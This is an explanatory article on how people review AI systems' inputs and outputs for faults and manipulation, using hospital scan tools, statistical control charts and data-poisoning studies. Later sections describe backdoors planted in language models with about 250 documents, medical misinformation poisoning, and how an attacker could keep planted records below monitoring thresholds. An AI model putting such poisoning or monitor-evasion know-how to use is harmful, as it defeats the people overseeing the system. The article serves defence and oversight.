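# Human review of AI inputs and outputs for signs of manipulation

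## What reviewers do at the input and output of an AI system

Human review of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means having people check its inputs, its outputs, or both. These reviewers have some power to stop, correct or report what they find. They look for accidental faults, such as a blurred image or a wrong label, and for manipulation, where someone has altered or planted data to change what the system does. Often the same people look for both, since a wrong result can look the same whatever caused it.

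The input stage of an AI system includes both the examples developers give it to learn from and the new cases users later give it to work on. The output stage begins when a result is available and ends when a person or another machine acts on it. For example, a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in head scans goes through both stages, and people can check it at several points.

### One scan, from training data to treatment

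Bleeding inside the skull can kill, and doctors look for it with computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays to make images of the head in slices. Several companies sell software that analyzes these images and flags the ones likely to show bleeding.

The software learns from scans that people have labelled. The Radiological Society of North America built a public collection of these for a competition in 2019. According to RSNA (2020), 60 volunteer neuroradiologists marked each of 874,035 images as normal or abnormal and named the type of bleeding. The images came from 25,312 examinations at hospitals in the United States and Brazil. These volunteers were the first people who could notice a problem with the data.

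Reviewers get another chance to check the data when a team prepares it for a new use. For *Automated Intracranial Hemorrhage Segmentation in CT Images Using Attention U-Net* (2026), radiologists outlined the bleeding in images from this collection, and quality control then removed 339 images in which the outlined area covered more than 40% of the picture. Teams often can't check everything twice, however. *A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism* (2022) had too many examinations for a second reader to review them all. It recommended concentrating on the smaller sets of scans used to tune and test a model, because models tolerate unsystematic mistakes in their training data. That approach is reasonable for slips of attention but weaker against someone who deliberately plants wrong labels, because planted errors can be systematic.

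Next, a patient arrives and a technologist takes a new scan. Someone can then check that the scan is complete, sharp and of a kind the tool can read. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists patient movement, traces of earlier surgery and unfamiliar scanners among the conditions in which such tools do badly. Someone can also check that the tool has processed the scan at all. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025), a study at the University Hospital of Poitiers in France, excluded 67 of 819 scans of injured patients because the image archive held no AI report for them.

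The Poitiers tool either marked the suspicious areas and attached a short report, or issued a report reading "no findings". A resident, a doctor still in training, wrote a preliminary report on the scan, and a senior radiologist validated it. During the day both could see the tool's result immediately, so two people could question it before anyone relied on it. Between midnight and half past eight the residents worked without the tool, and the senior radiologist used it the next morning. Only the senior radiologist could then question its result, some hours later, when a colleague in the emergency department might already have acted on the preliminary report.

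The doctor who treats the patient makes the last check. Poitiers requires neurosurgical advice for any bleeding inside the skull, and a doctor at the bedside can see things the scan does not show, such as whether the patient is awake and talking.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human is "in the loop" when nothing takes effect until they approve it, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene.

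The bleeding detector can involve both arrangements at once. A radiologist decides the content of the report and signs it, and so is in the loop for the diagnosis. But many of these tools also reorder the queue of unread scans so that suspected bleeds come first. If the new order takes effect without anyone's approval, the radiologist is only on the loop for the queue, and a patient whose bleed the tool missed may wait longer than they would have without it.

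Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm from automated controls. In the debate about autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human provides labels and corrections that help train the model, and need not approve anything.

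The debate over robotic weapons produced the clearest definitions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted these weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that select targets and fire under an operator who can override them, and those that need no human. It also quoted the US Air Force's expectation that people would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that a US Department of Defense directive used "semi-autonomous" for what many others called human-in-the-loop weapons.

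A person is "on the loop" only if they can override the system. *Losing Humanity* described a German system for shooting down incoming projectiles whose operator "only has to monitor" it, but could not establish whether the operator had the power to stop it. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. The same test is worth applying to a person who monitors an AI system through a hospital dashboard.

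### The reviewer's jobs

"Reviewer" covers several jobs that need different information. The radiology department of the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, describes these jobs in unusual practical detail in *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers 17 tools that the department built itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. None of them is a bleeding detector, but the work around them is much the same.

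Some reviewers decide which data the system receives. During training, these are the people who label the scans and check their quality. Once the system is in use, much of this screening happens through rules that people write and revise. For example, a Mayo tool that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing on scans from a new type of scanner, so the team changed the rules to exclude images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than half a millimetre.

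Other reviewers approve single results. For four of the Mayo tools, radiologists use a viewer to accept a result, send it to imaging specialists for rework, or reject it. For another four, specialists correct the tool's outlines before a clinician inspects them. Cook and colleagues describe all 17 tools as having a human in the loop, but for the remaining nine the department records no formal decision by the reviewer, so nobody can later count how often those reviewers disagreed with the tool.

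Approving results one by one does not replace watching totals over time, because a reviewer has nothing to approve when results stop arriving. In two cases, the weekly number of runs fell to zero. Before the department began systematic monitoring in 2024, radiologists often reported missing results themselves, but by the time they did, the gap was already delaying their work.

Reviewers have to investigate an unusual total to find its cause. One of the two tools had stopped because someone had changed the text description attached to the scans, so the software that routes images no longer recognised them. The other had stopped receiving images after a change in technical architecture. In another case, reviewers' clicks on a body-measurement tool rose well above the expected range because a new user had been clicking on the wrong tool's results. The artery tool's failures took longest to explain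 because staff reported them one at a time and each looked unique. The team noticed the pattern of large images and thin slices only when it compared the cases at an annual review. Until then, each failure had slowed the work, as the median time to finish a case was 44 minutes without the tool's outline and 19 minutes with it.

Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the system. The Mayo team formally retired the second of the two silent tools after learning that another model already did the same job. That decision was easy, but stopping a tool that people still depend on is harder, and the person reading scans usually doesn't have the authority to do it.

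Mayo is probably not typical. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, write that hospitals commonly leave radiology tools unmonitored after installing them. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes the monitoring that does exist as frequently manual, reactive and ad hoc. One review job can also depend on another. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) considers a tool that would clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, and notes that this would also end the usual audits, which look for discrepancies in radiologists' work. As one replacement, it suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the tool has called normal.

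### Task layer and oversight layer

Gaube and colleagues offer a way to record who does each of these jobs. They separate the task layer, the work that the AI system performs or assists, from the oversight layer, the work of watching and correcting it. Each layer includes a task, technology, people and an organisation with its rules and time limits. For the head scans, the task layer includes the bleeding detector, the radiologists and emergency doctors who use it, and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer includes the audit software, the senior radiologist who investigates errors, the safety officer who watches for a decline in accuracy, and the hours the hospital gives them for it.

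These layers are roles, and one person can hold several. A radiologist works in the task layer when reading a scan with an AI tool's help, and in the oversight layer when overriding the tool's answer and reporting that it keeps making the same mistake.

Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer into at least three kinds of oversight:

- Real-time oversight deals with single results before they do harm. The radiologist compares the tool's answer with the images and the patient's history, and can ignore it or correct the report.
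- Systemic oversight looks across many cases, for example every week or month. Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers look for clusters of overrides or changes in the rate of alerts. They can have the model retrained, restrict it to certain patients or suspend it.
- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. Compliance officers and regulators work from audits and reports of serious incidents, and can order retraining or withdraw a certificate.

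Reviewers at each level follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. When a problem is too big for one level to fix, its reviewers escalate it to another. For example, a radiologist's complaint about three odd scans could end with a clinical lead switching the tool off for one group of patients.

The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, and there is little evidence for it so far. Its developers filled in their template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin pumps and diagnosis from scans, and found gaps. In the hiring case, they wrote down the duties of the two designated overseers and found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. Nobody has yet shown that a hospital using the template harms fewer patients. Gaube and colleagues include "spotting malicious manipulation" as part of oversight, but their head-scan example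 covers only unintended dangers, such as poor images, overconfident scores and tired staff. A hospital that copied the example would have assigned nobody to look for tampering.

### What a reviewer needs

A person assigned to a role may not be able to perform it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that someone who oversees a system is effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

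A reviewer needs what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, which means knowing enough, though not everything, to see that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. The reviewer also needs causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. How much depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while with a tool that ranks university applicants, the reviewer may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the fault. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that by default ignores what the reviewer does.

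Self-control means that the reviewer can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. The fourth condition, fitting intentions, means that the reviewer must want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Milder conflicts also count, such as when a manager has to guard against unfair hiring but has been told to invite only the best-looking candidates. When the risk is manipulation, a reviewer may also be working with the manipulator.

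Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions together as amounting to moral responsibility, so a reviewer who lacked the knowledge or the power to prevent a harm was not morally responsible for preventing it. The conditions come from conceptual argument, not measurement. They are deliberately vague because how much knowledge or power is "sufficient" depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how an organisation should decide. Measures meant to strengthen the conditions can also have opposing effects. For example, requiring reviewers to justify every override in writing might make them more careful, or it might lead them to stop overriding.

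They are still useful for finding what is missing. The night resident in Poitiers could diagnose the patient but could not oversee the tool, because the resident did not know what it had found. The senior radiologist knew in the morning, but by then may have had less power to change the outcome. A radiologist who sees one scan at a time, however skilled and motivated, lacks the knowledge to notice a small change spread over thousands of scans.

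### Measuring a check

How well a check works depends on three proportions, whether a person or a program carries it out. Sensitivity is the share of bad items that the check flags. The false-positive rate is the share of good items that it flags. The base rate is the share of all items that are bad, and it doesn't depend on the check.

Mabit and colleagues give the counts for the Poitiers tool. Two experts who had not seen the tool's results checked all 682 scans for bleeding. A "bad" item here is a scan that shows bleeding.

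| | Tool flagged the scan | Tool did not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 87 | 11 | 98 |
| No bleeding | 46 | 538 | 584 |
| Total | 133 | 549 | 682 |

The sensitivity is 87 out of 98, or 88.8%. The false-positive rate is 46 out of 584, or 7.9%. The base rate is 98 out of 682, or 14.4%. A radiologist looking at an alert most wants to know the chance that the alert is right, which is 87 out of 133, or about 65%.

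This last figure changes with the base rate even if the tool stays the same. Fang and colleagues give approximate base rates at their own hospital of 30% for emergency scans, 15% for inpatients and 5% for outpatients. If the Poitiers tool kept its sensitivity and false-positive rate in all three groups, it would raise about 266 correct alerts and 55 false ones among 1,000 emergency scans, so 83% of its alerts would be right. Among 1,000 outpatient scans, it would raise about 44 correct alerts and 75 false ones, so only 37% would be right. Real tools' sensitivity and false-positive rates vary somewhat between patient groups, but it is well established that a lower base rate means a larger share of false alerts. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) estimates that some 40 to 50% of alerts are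 false where bleeding is uncommon.

On the night shifts, residents caught 18 of 21 bleeds, a sensitivity of 85.7%, and raised one false alarm in 143 scans without bleeding. The tool caught two of the three bleeds they missed but raised six false alarms in the same 143 scans. Mabit and colleagues therefore put the combined sensitivity of resident and tool at 95.2%, still with one false alarm. The residents never saw the tool's results at night, so this is a calculation of how the two would have performed together. It is a best case because it assumes, in effect, that a resident would have accepted both correct alerts and dismissed the false ones.

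For someone who reviews the tool's outputs, the bad items in the table are the tool's wrong answers, of which there were 57 in 682 scans, or 8.4%. Of the 549 scans that the tool did not flag, 11 were wrong, so a reviewer going through those would come across a missed bleed about once in fifty scans. Deliberately altered scans are presumably much rarer than these ordinary errors, and a reviewer looking for them could go through a great many good scans before coming across one.

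## What makes a trend suspicious

A reviewer may never see the one altered scan among thousands of good ones, but someone who alters many scans may change the overall statistics. The share of cases a tool flags could rise, or this month's scans could look different from last year's. These statistics also change for many harmless reasons, so a reviewer needs to know how large a change deserves attention, and then what caused it.

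### Anomalies, trends, drift and manipulation

A trend becomes suspicious when ordinary variation does not explain it and it may have a faulty or hostile cause. A trend is a change across many items, each of which may look normal. If a tool that used to flag 20 scans a day flags 25 a day for a month, no single scan stands out. An anomaly, by contrast, is a single item that does not fit, such as a scan whose record gives the patient's age as 140, and a reviewer can usually judge it by looking at it.

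Drift is a gradual change in the data, or in a model's accuracy, that nobody intended, whereas manipulation is deliberate. Some writers use "drift" more broadly. For example, *FMMO* (2026), which presents a framework for monitoring models in use, also counts sudden shifts as drift.

A reviewer can see an anomaly or a trend in the data. Whether it comes from drift or manipulation depends on what people did and what they intended, which the data may not show.

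Manipulation does not always produce a trend. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes "dormant" poisoning, which has no effect until a crisis or a particular trigger activates it. Until then, a chart of the system's results could stay flat.

### The same curve from different causes

Suppose a hospital tool checks 500 scans a day and normally flags 4% of them, or 20. Over a few weeks, the figure rises to 5%, or 25. At least four different events could cause that increase.

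A trend may appear because the hospital bought a new scanner. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google tool that reads breast X-rays and decides which women to call back for more tests. It would have recalled 10.9% of the women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer.

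Or it may be winter, when more people slip on ice and injure their heads. The tool would then be right to flag more scans, and the same weeks of earlier years should show a similar rise. Weather can also make a tool less accurate. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) followed a model that predicts which patients will miss appointments at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. During heat waves, floods and winter storms, the share of missed appointments rose by about 5.5 percentage points from a baseline of 18.8%, and the model became worse at predicting which patients would miss them.

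A change in who is referred can have the same effect. At the base rates used earlier, the Poitiers bleeding detector would flag about 32% of emergency scans and 12% of outpatient scans. If a hospital scanned equal numbers of each, the detector would flag 22% of all scans. If emergency patients grew to 60% of the total, it would flag 24%, even though its accuracy within each group had not changed.

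Finally, someone may be adding five doctored scans a day, perhaps to support false insurance claims, and the tool flags each one. Such campaigns can be slow. Hershkovitz describes the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that puts manipulated material into open sources such as Wikipedia, where developers may later collect it to train language models. The memorandum dates the case from 2014 to 2025. Manipulated material that arrives over years could look much like an ordinary change in what people write about.

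The shape of a curve is not a reliable guide to its cause. A slow rise may look like a change in patients but come from new equipment. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which chronic patients will need hospital care. In mid-2023, its monitoring system detected a shift in one input, the patient's latest result for a blood enzyme called lactate dehydrogenase. Investigators traced the shift to a new test kit that Clalit's laboratories had adopted in March. Although the switch was a single decision, the values changed gradually over the next 18 months, presumably because each patient's old result stayed on file until their next test.

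The harm in that case would have been small. Noori and colleagues estimate that after 18 months, predicted risk would have shifted by more than 0.1 percentage points for almost 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. They add that the same shift in a more important input could have mattered more.

### How a control chart works

A control chart separates unusual days from ordinary ones. For the tool that flags 4% of 500 scans, it works like this:

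1. Take a period when everything was working normally and find the average, which here is 20 flags a day.
2. Work out how much the count varies by chance. If each scan independently has a 4% chance of a flag, the standard deviation is √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 4.4 flags.
3. Draw limits three standard deviations above and below the average, at about 33.1 and 6.9.
4. Plot each day's count, and investigate if it reaches 34 or more, or falls to 6 or fewer.

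If the true rate stays at 4%, chance alone produces a day with 34 or more flags about once every 460 days. If the rate jumped to 8%, the chart would usually signal on the first day.

A rise to 5% is much harder to detect. The average day then has 25 flags, and the chance of reaching the 34 needed for a signal is only about 4.5% a day. The chart therefore takes 22 days on average to signal, and there is about a one in four chance that it will take more than 30 days. (A common shortcut that replaces the exact probabilities with a bell curve gives an average of about 25 days.)

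Narrowing the limits to two standard deviations would detect the change sooner, after about four days on average, but it would also raise a false alarm about once a month. A team that has to investigate false alarms that often may stop investigating properly.

In practice the chart will probably do worse than this, because real counts vary more than the formula assumes. Weekends differ from weekdays, and one bus crash can send several injured people to the same hospital. A hospital can set the limits from the variation in its own past counts instead of the formula, but those limits are usually wider, and the chart then takes longer to detect a change.

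### How a cumulative sum works

The control chart evaluates each day separately, so it can miss counts that stay slightly high for three weeks. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the small daily differences from the expected count.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* explains the usual method. Reviewers choose a reference value a little above the normal average, commonly by half a standard deviation. For the hospital tool, this value is about 22.2 flags. Each day, they subtract it from the day's count and add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero so that a run of quiet days cannot hide a later rise. They raise an alarm when the total passes a limit, commonly five standard deviations, or about 22 flags here. They can use a second total to detect falls in the same way.

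These invented counts show what might happen after the rate has moved to 5%:

| Day | Flags | Flags minus 22.2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 27 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 21 | −1.2 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 26 | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 29 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 23 | 0.8 | 16.8 |
| 7 | 25 | 2.8 | 19.6 |
| 8 | 28 | 5.8 | 25.4 |

No single day comes near 34, but the total passes 22 on day 8. Eight days is roughly the average wait, since at 25 flags a day the total grows by about 2.8 a day. With these settings, the cumulative sum also raises fewer false alarms than the upper daily limit.

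The textbook chapter compares the two charts for changes of different sizes. It assumes measurements that follow a bell curve, and counts how many measurements pass, on average, before an alarm:

| Size of the change, in standard deviations | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The control chart detects very large changes slightly faster, so many organisations run both. Another option is a moving average that gives the most weight to recent days. It is nearly as good as whichever chart is better for small or very large changes.

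A cumulative sum also helps to estimate when a change began, because an investigator can look back to the last day the total was zero. This estimate can be wrong. In the chapter's example, the average rises at the eighth measurement and the chart signals at the twelfth, but the total had been above zero since the second. An investigator who relied on this estimate would look for a cause six measurements too early.

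An attacker who knows the settings can also stay below them. In the hospital example, half a standard deviation is about two flags a day. Someone who planted that many doctored scans would get about 80 through before the cumulative sum signalled, and over 300 before the control chart did. Monitoring totals limits how fast someone can plant records unnoticed, but a patient attacker can still plant many.

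### What one reviewer would see

A reviewer who sees 20 of the 500 scans each day would see an average of 0.8 flags a day at the old rate and 1.0 at the new rate, or one extra flag a week. The reviewer would see no flags on about 44% of days before the change and 36% of days after it.

Nobody could notice this change by paying closer attention. Even a reviewer who wrote down every flag would need about 170 working days for the expected excess to reach three standard deviations. Twenty-five reviewers could share the 500 scans, do excellent work on each one, and all miss a change that a daily total of their flags would reveal in about a week. This is a practical reason for the systemic oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe.

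### Measuring change in the inputs

The charts above count results, but a team can also check whether the data going into a tool have changed. One common measure is the population stability index, which lenders use to check whether today's loan applicants resemble those their scoring model was trained on.

To calculate it, divide an input into groups and find each group's share of the old data and the new data. For each group, subtract the old share from the new share, and multiply the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old share. Then add up the results:

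PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

For example, suppose the share of scans with thin slices rises from 20% to 30%, the share with thick slices falls from 30% to 20%, and the share with medium slices stays at 50%. The thin and thick groups each contribute 0.10 × ln(1.5), or about 0.041, and the medium group contributes nothing. The index is therefore about 0.08.

By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and anything higher a large one. These rules of thumb do not measure harm, so a tool that fails on small subsets of its inputs could have a serious problem even at 0.08.

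The index is also poor at detecting small changes in rare events. For the share of scans flagged, the move from 4% to 5% gives an index of only about 0.002, which counts as stable under the usual rule, although the number of flags has risen by a quarter. The index is also calculated for one input at a time, so it can miss a change in how inputs combine. If old patients used to have thick slices and young patients thin ones, and this reversed, the distributions of age and slice thickness could each stay exactly the same.

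### Monitoring models in use

Hospitals watch inputs partly because they often learn too late whether a tool was right. *FMMO* is meant for settings where the true answers are late, incomplete or missing, and recommends combining its own early warnings with checks on several inputs together and on the model's confidence. A change in inputs shows only that accuracy is at risk, since the model may still handle the new data well.

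*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes the time and expertise needed to check the accuracy of past results by hand as prohibitive. It also cites research suggesting that over 90% of AI models can lose accuracy over time. It says this is most often due to subtle changes in the input data, such as new imaging protocols or replaced devices.

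Kelly and colleagues ran into these problems when they installed Google's breast-screening tool at 12 sites in London. The tool's answers did not affect any patient's care during the trial, which began in late 2023. The team had set the tool's threshold with data from about 2016. After two weeks, the tool was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team could not yet know which women had cancer, so it adjusted the threshold based on the recall rate instead.

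The gap was large enough to see without a sophisticated chart, but its cause was harder to establish. Kelly and colleagues believe that the X-ray machines, the mix of women and the human readers had all changed during the eight years, with the readers becoming less likely to recall healthy women. If so, the readers' decisions were not a fixed standard for judging the tool. The weekly figures also varied so much that the team found drift difficult to detect. Doctors found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in the trial, so a drop in the tool's sensitivity could easily have gone unnoticed for weeks.

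Good records make this work easier. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that logs each result's inputs, output, time and model version, and what the clinician did with it. In New York, a similar log of 2.9 million predictions showed that patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments, while the model had predicted 31.7%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of all predictions, so an overall average would have hidden the problem almost completely.

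Hospitals that share a tool face the same problem. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes a separate monitor for each site but has tested this only in a simulation. Arithmetic supports the idea. Suppose five hospitals each send 100 scans a day to the tool that flags 4%, and one hospital's rate rises to 9%. The combined rate rises to 5%, and the daily control chart would take about three weeks to signal the change. A chart for that hospital alone would signal it in two or three days. Running five charts would produce more false alarms, about one a month in total.

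Software might also help sort the alarms. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes a program that sorts changes in diagnosis codes by their likely cause, such as a new edition of the coding system or the use of AI tools. The demonstration uses synthetic data, and the paper acknowledges that the program may misclassify changes and that human review remains necessary. It also warns that overconfident labels could lead staff to dismiss alerts that deserve investigation. This seems the greater danger for manipulation, because an attacker would presumably try to imitate changes that the program labels harmless.

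### From an alarm to a cause

Medicine has used these charts on people for longer than on AI, and the results show that an alarm can have very different causes. Evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a British public inquiry into a hospital's response to a rise in baby deaths, describes a study of death rates among the patients of 1,009 family doctors. Twelve doctors crossed the alarm threshold between 1993 and 1999. One was Harold Shipman, who was convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 of his patients. The other eleven worked in areas with more care homes for the elderly than average, which could explain the higher death rates among their patients.

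The chart alone did not show which of the twelve was a murderer. According to the same evidence, an assessment would have found no innocent explanation for Shipman's figures, about 18 months before people raised concerns. The study was retrospective, so we do not know whether a real assessment in the 1990s would have been as thorough. It still suggests that a team should expect most alarms to have innocent explanations but follow up every one.

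The first step is to check the data. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* used a cumulative sum to track newborns with low Apgar scores, which rate a baby's condition just after birth. It counted 27 low scores in a year, ten more than expected, and the chart signalled. The paper advises investigators to confirm that the records are accurate before they consider worse care as the cause, since a signal shows only that the rate has changed.

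Next, the team can break the total down by scanner, site, time of day and referring doctor, and compare the date the rise began with a list of other changes around that time. If a new scanner seems to be responsible, the team should remove its scans from the total and see whether the rise disappears. It is easy to skip this test once someone has offered a plausible explanation, and an attacker could exploit this by starting just after a known change.

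Much of the information needed at this point is not in the data. Laboratory staff know that the test kit changed in March, and a technologist knows that the new scanner's settings were wrong for a week. A receptionist may know that a patient with an ordinary record never came to the hospital. People nearby also hear complaints and rumours. In Shipman's case, a local undertaker and doctors at a neighbouring practice raised the concerns without using a chart.

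Such clues can be wrong or malicious, and the person who offers an innocent explanation may have made the change. But they can point to a cause even when the totals have not moved. A few planted records among thousands would not trigger an alarm, and a clerk who cannot find the patients might be the only person who could notice.

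## Checking the data a model learns from

Data poisoning is the manipulation of data that a model learns from. Reviewers can help guard against it by checking where a record came from, as when a clerk tries to find the patients it describes and cannot, and by looking for signs of manipulation in the record itself. They need to catch poisoned data early, because once a model has learned from the data, it can carry the effect into every later case, and deleting the data does not undo the training.

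### What poisoned data look like

A wrong label is the easiest kind of tampering to see. In a collection of head scans, anyone who can read a scan can see that the label "no bleeding" is wrong for one with an obvious bleed. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people and programs could pick clean images out of poisoned collections. People were good at spotting changed labels, and much better than the programs, but they still missed many.

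An altered image is much harder to recognise when its label is correct. The attacker changes a photograph of a cat very slightly and keeps the label "cat", so a reviewer has no mismatch to find. Similar alterations can also fool a finished tool, but here the aim is to change what the tool learns. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) report in *SAGE* that 48 professional annotators in Zeng's experiment inspected 16 kinds of attack and missed over 86% of the altered, correctly labelled images. Someone who flagged one image in seven at random would miss about as many. The images came from a standard research collection of tiny photographs, so the figure may not apply to radiologists viewing full-size scans, though attackers try to keep these changes too small for anyone to notice.

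A planted document is a text that someone has put where developers will collect it. Some are obvious to anyone who reads far enough. The AI company Anthropic shows one that opens with an ordinary sentence about how plant cells take up phosphate, followed by an odd tag and then random words and symbols in several languages.

Other planted texts read like normal articles. The New York hospital group NYU Langone describes a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. Surgeons do operate on the brains of awake patients, using local anaesthetic, so a reviewer without medical training might not see what is wrong. The researchers also showed that a fake article can be hidden in a web page's code. A reviewer who opened the page in a browser wouldn't see the article, so reviewers need to read the text that the collecting program saved.

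### How few documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on language models of four sizes, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained the models from scratch. The largest model learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), over 20 times as many as the smallest model normally received.

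The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each set of training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the user's text contains a certain phrase. Here, the phrase would make the model produce gibberish. The team also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller model sizes and trained every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

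To test them, the team gave each model 300 pieces of text with and without the phrase, and measured how unpredictable its output became. On their scale, a rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 planted documents, the rise was over 200 for models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough for any model. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

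Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

The study has important limits. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which does little harm, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found more dangerous behaviours harder to plant. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training companies give a model before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. It is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough to plant a backdoor in models with far more than 13 billion parameters.

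In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues added AI-written medical misinformation to a copy of the Pile, a popular collection of training text. The misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. NYU Langone reports that standard medical tests also failed to detect the poisoned models, which surprised the researchers.

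The increase in harmful answers was modest, but test scores did not change. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that test scores alone cannot be the main safety signal. A backdoor is even harder to find by testing, because an ordinary test is unlikely to include the phrase that triggers it. A team therefore can't rely on tests of the finished model to catch what its data reviewers missed.

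### How much reading a random sample takes

Nobody can read all the text that a large language model learns from, so reviewers read a random sample. If *f* is the share of documents that are planted and *n* is the number a reviewer reads, the chance of meeting at least one planted document is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The part in brackets is the chance that a single document is clean. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* documents are clean, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one is not.

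Suppose 250 of 10 million documents are planted, so *f* is 0.000025. A reviewer who reads 10,000 documents has about a 22% chance of coming across a planted one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 120,000. At one minute each, that would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises a planted document on sight. If not, *f* has to be multiplied by the share that the reviewer does recognise:

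| Share of planted documents recognised | Chance of catching one in 10,000 read | Documents to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22% | 120,000 |
| Half | 12% | 240,000 |
| 14% | 3.4% | 860,000 |

The first row might fit the gibberish documents. The last row uses the annotators' result for altered images, and only illustrates how poorly review could work on well-written misinformation.

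False alarms add to the work. A reviewer who caught every planted document but wrongly flagged one good document in 1,000 would raise about 40 false alarms for every planted document in the sample.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that larger collections make this worse. If the ordinary documents in Souly's experiment were about as long as the planted ones, the largest model learned from about 155 million documents. A reviewer would have to read about 1.9 million of them for a 95% chance of coming across one of the 250 planted ones, which would take more than 15 years of work at one minute per document.

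Once a reviewer finds one planted document, a computer search can locate the rest in minutes if they all contain the same odd phrase or come from the same website.

### Checking where data came from

A provenance record lists who supplied a piece of data, when it arrived, where it came from, and any changes since. Banerjee and Aarne include these records, along with filters for poisoned content, in one of their four defences for AI systems. The other three protect the computers, test the finished model and monitor it in use.

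Reviewers can often judge where data came from more easily than they can judge its content. A radiologist may be unable to see that someone has altered a scan, but the hospital that supposedly sent the scan can confirm whether it did. If the hospital kept a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, staff can calculate the code again for the copy in the training set. The two codes will differ if even one pixel has changed since the hospital recorded the checksum.

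Reviewers can ask many useful questions without medical knowledge, such as whether the clinic exists and why 300 scans arrived from it in one night. Timing can be a clue with web pages too, since NYU Langone describes attackers who post false articles online when they know programs will be collecting text.

This is probably the strongest case for using people to check training data. A program can flag an unusual date or a new address, but a person can phone the clinic and judge whether the explanation makes sense. For example, a clinic that sent 300 scans in one night may have been clearing a backlog.

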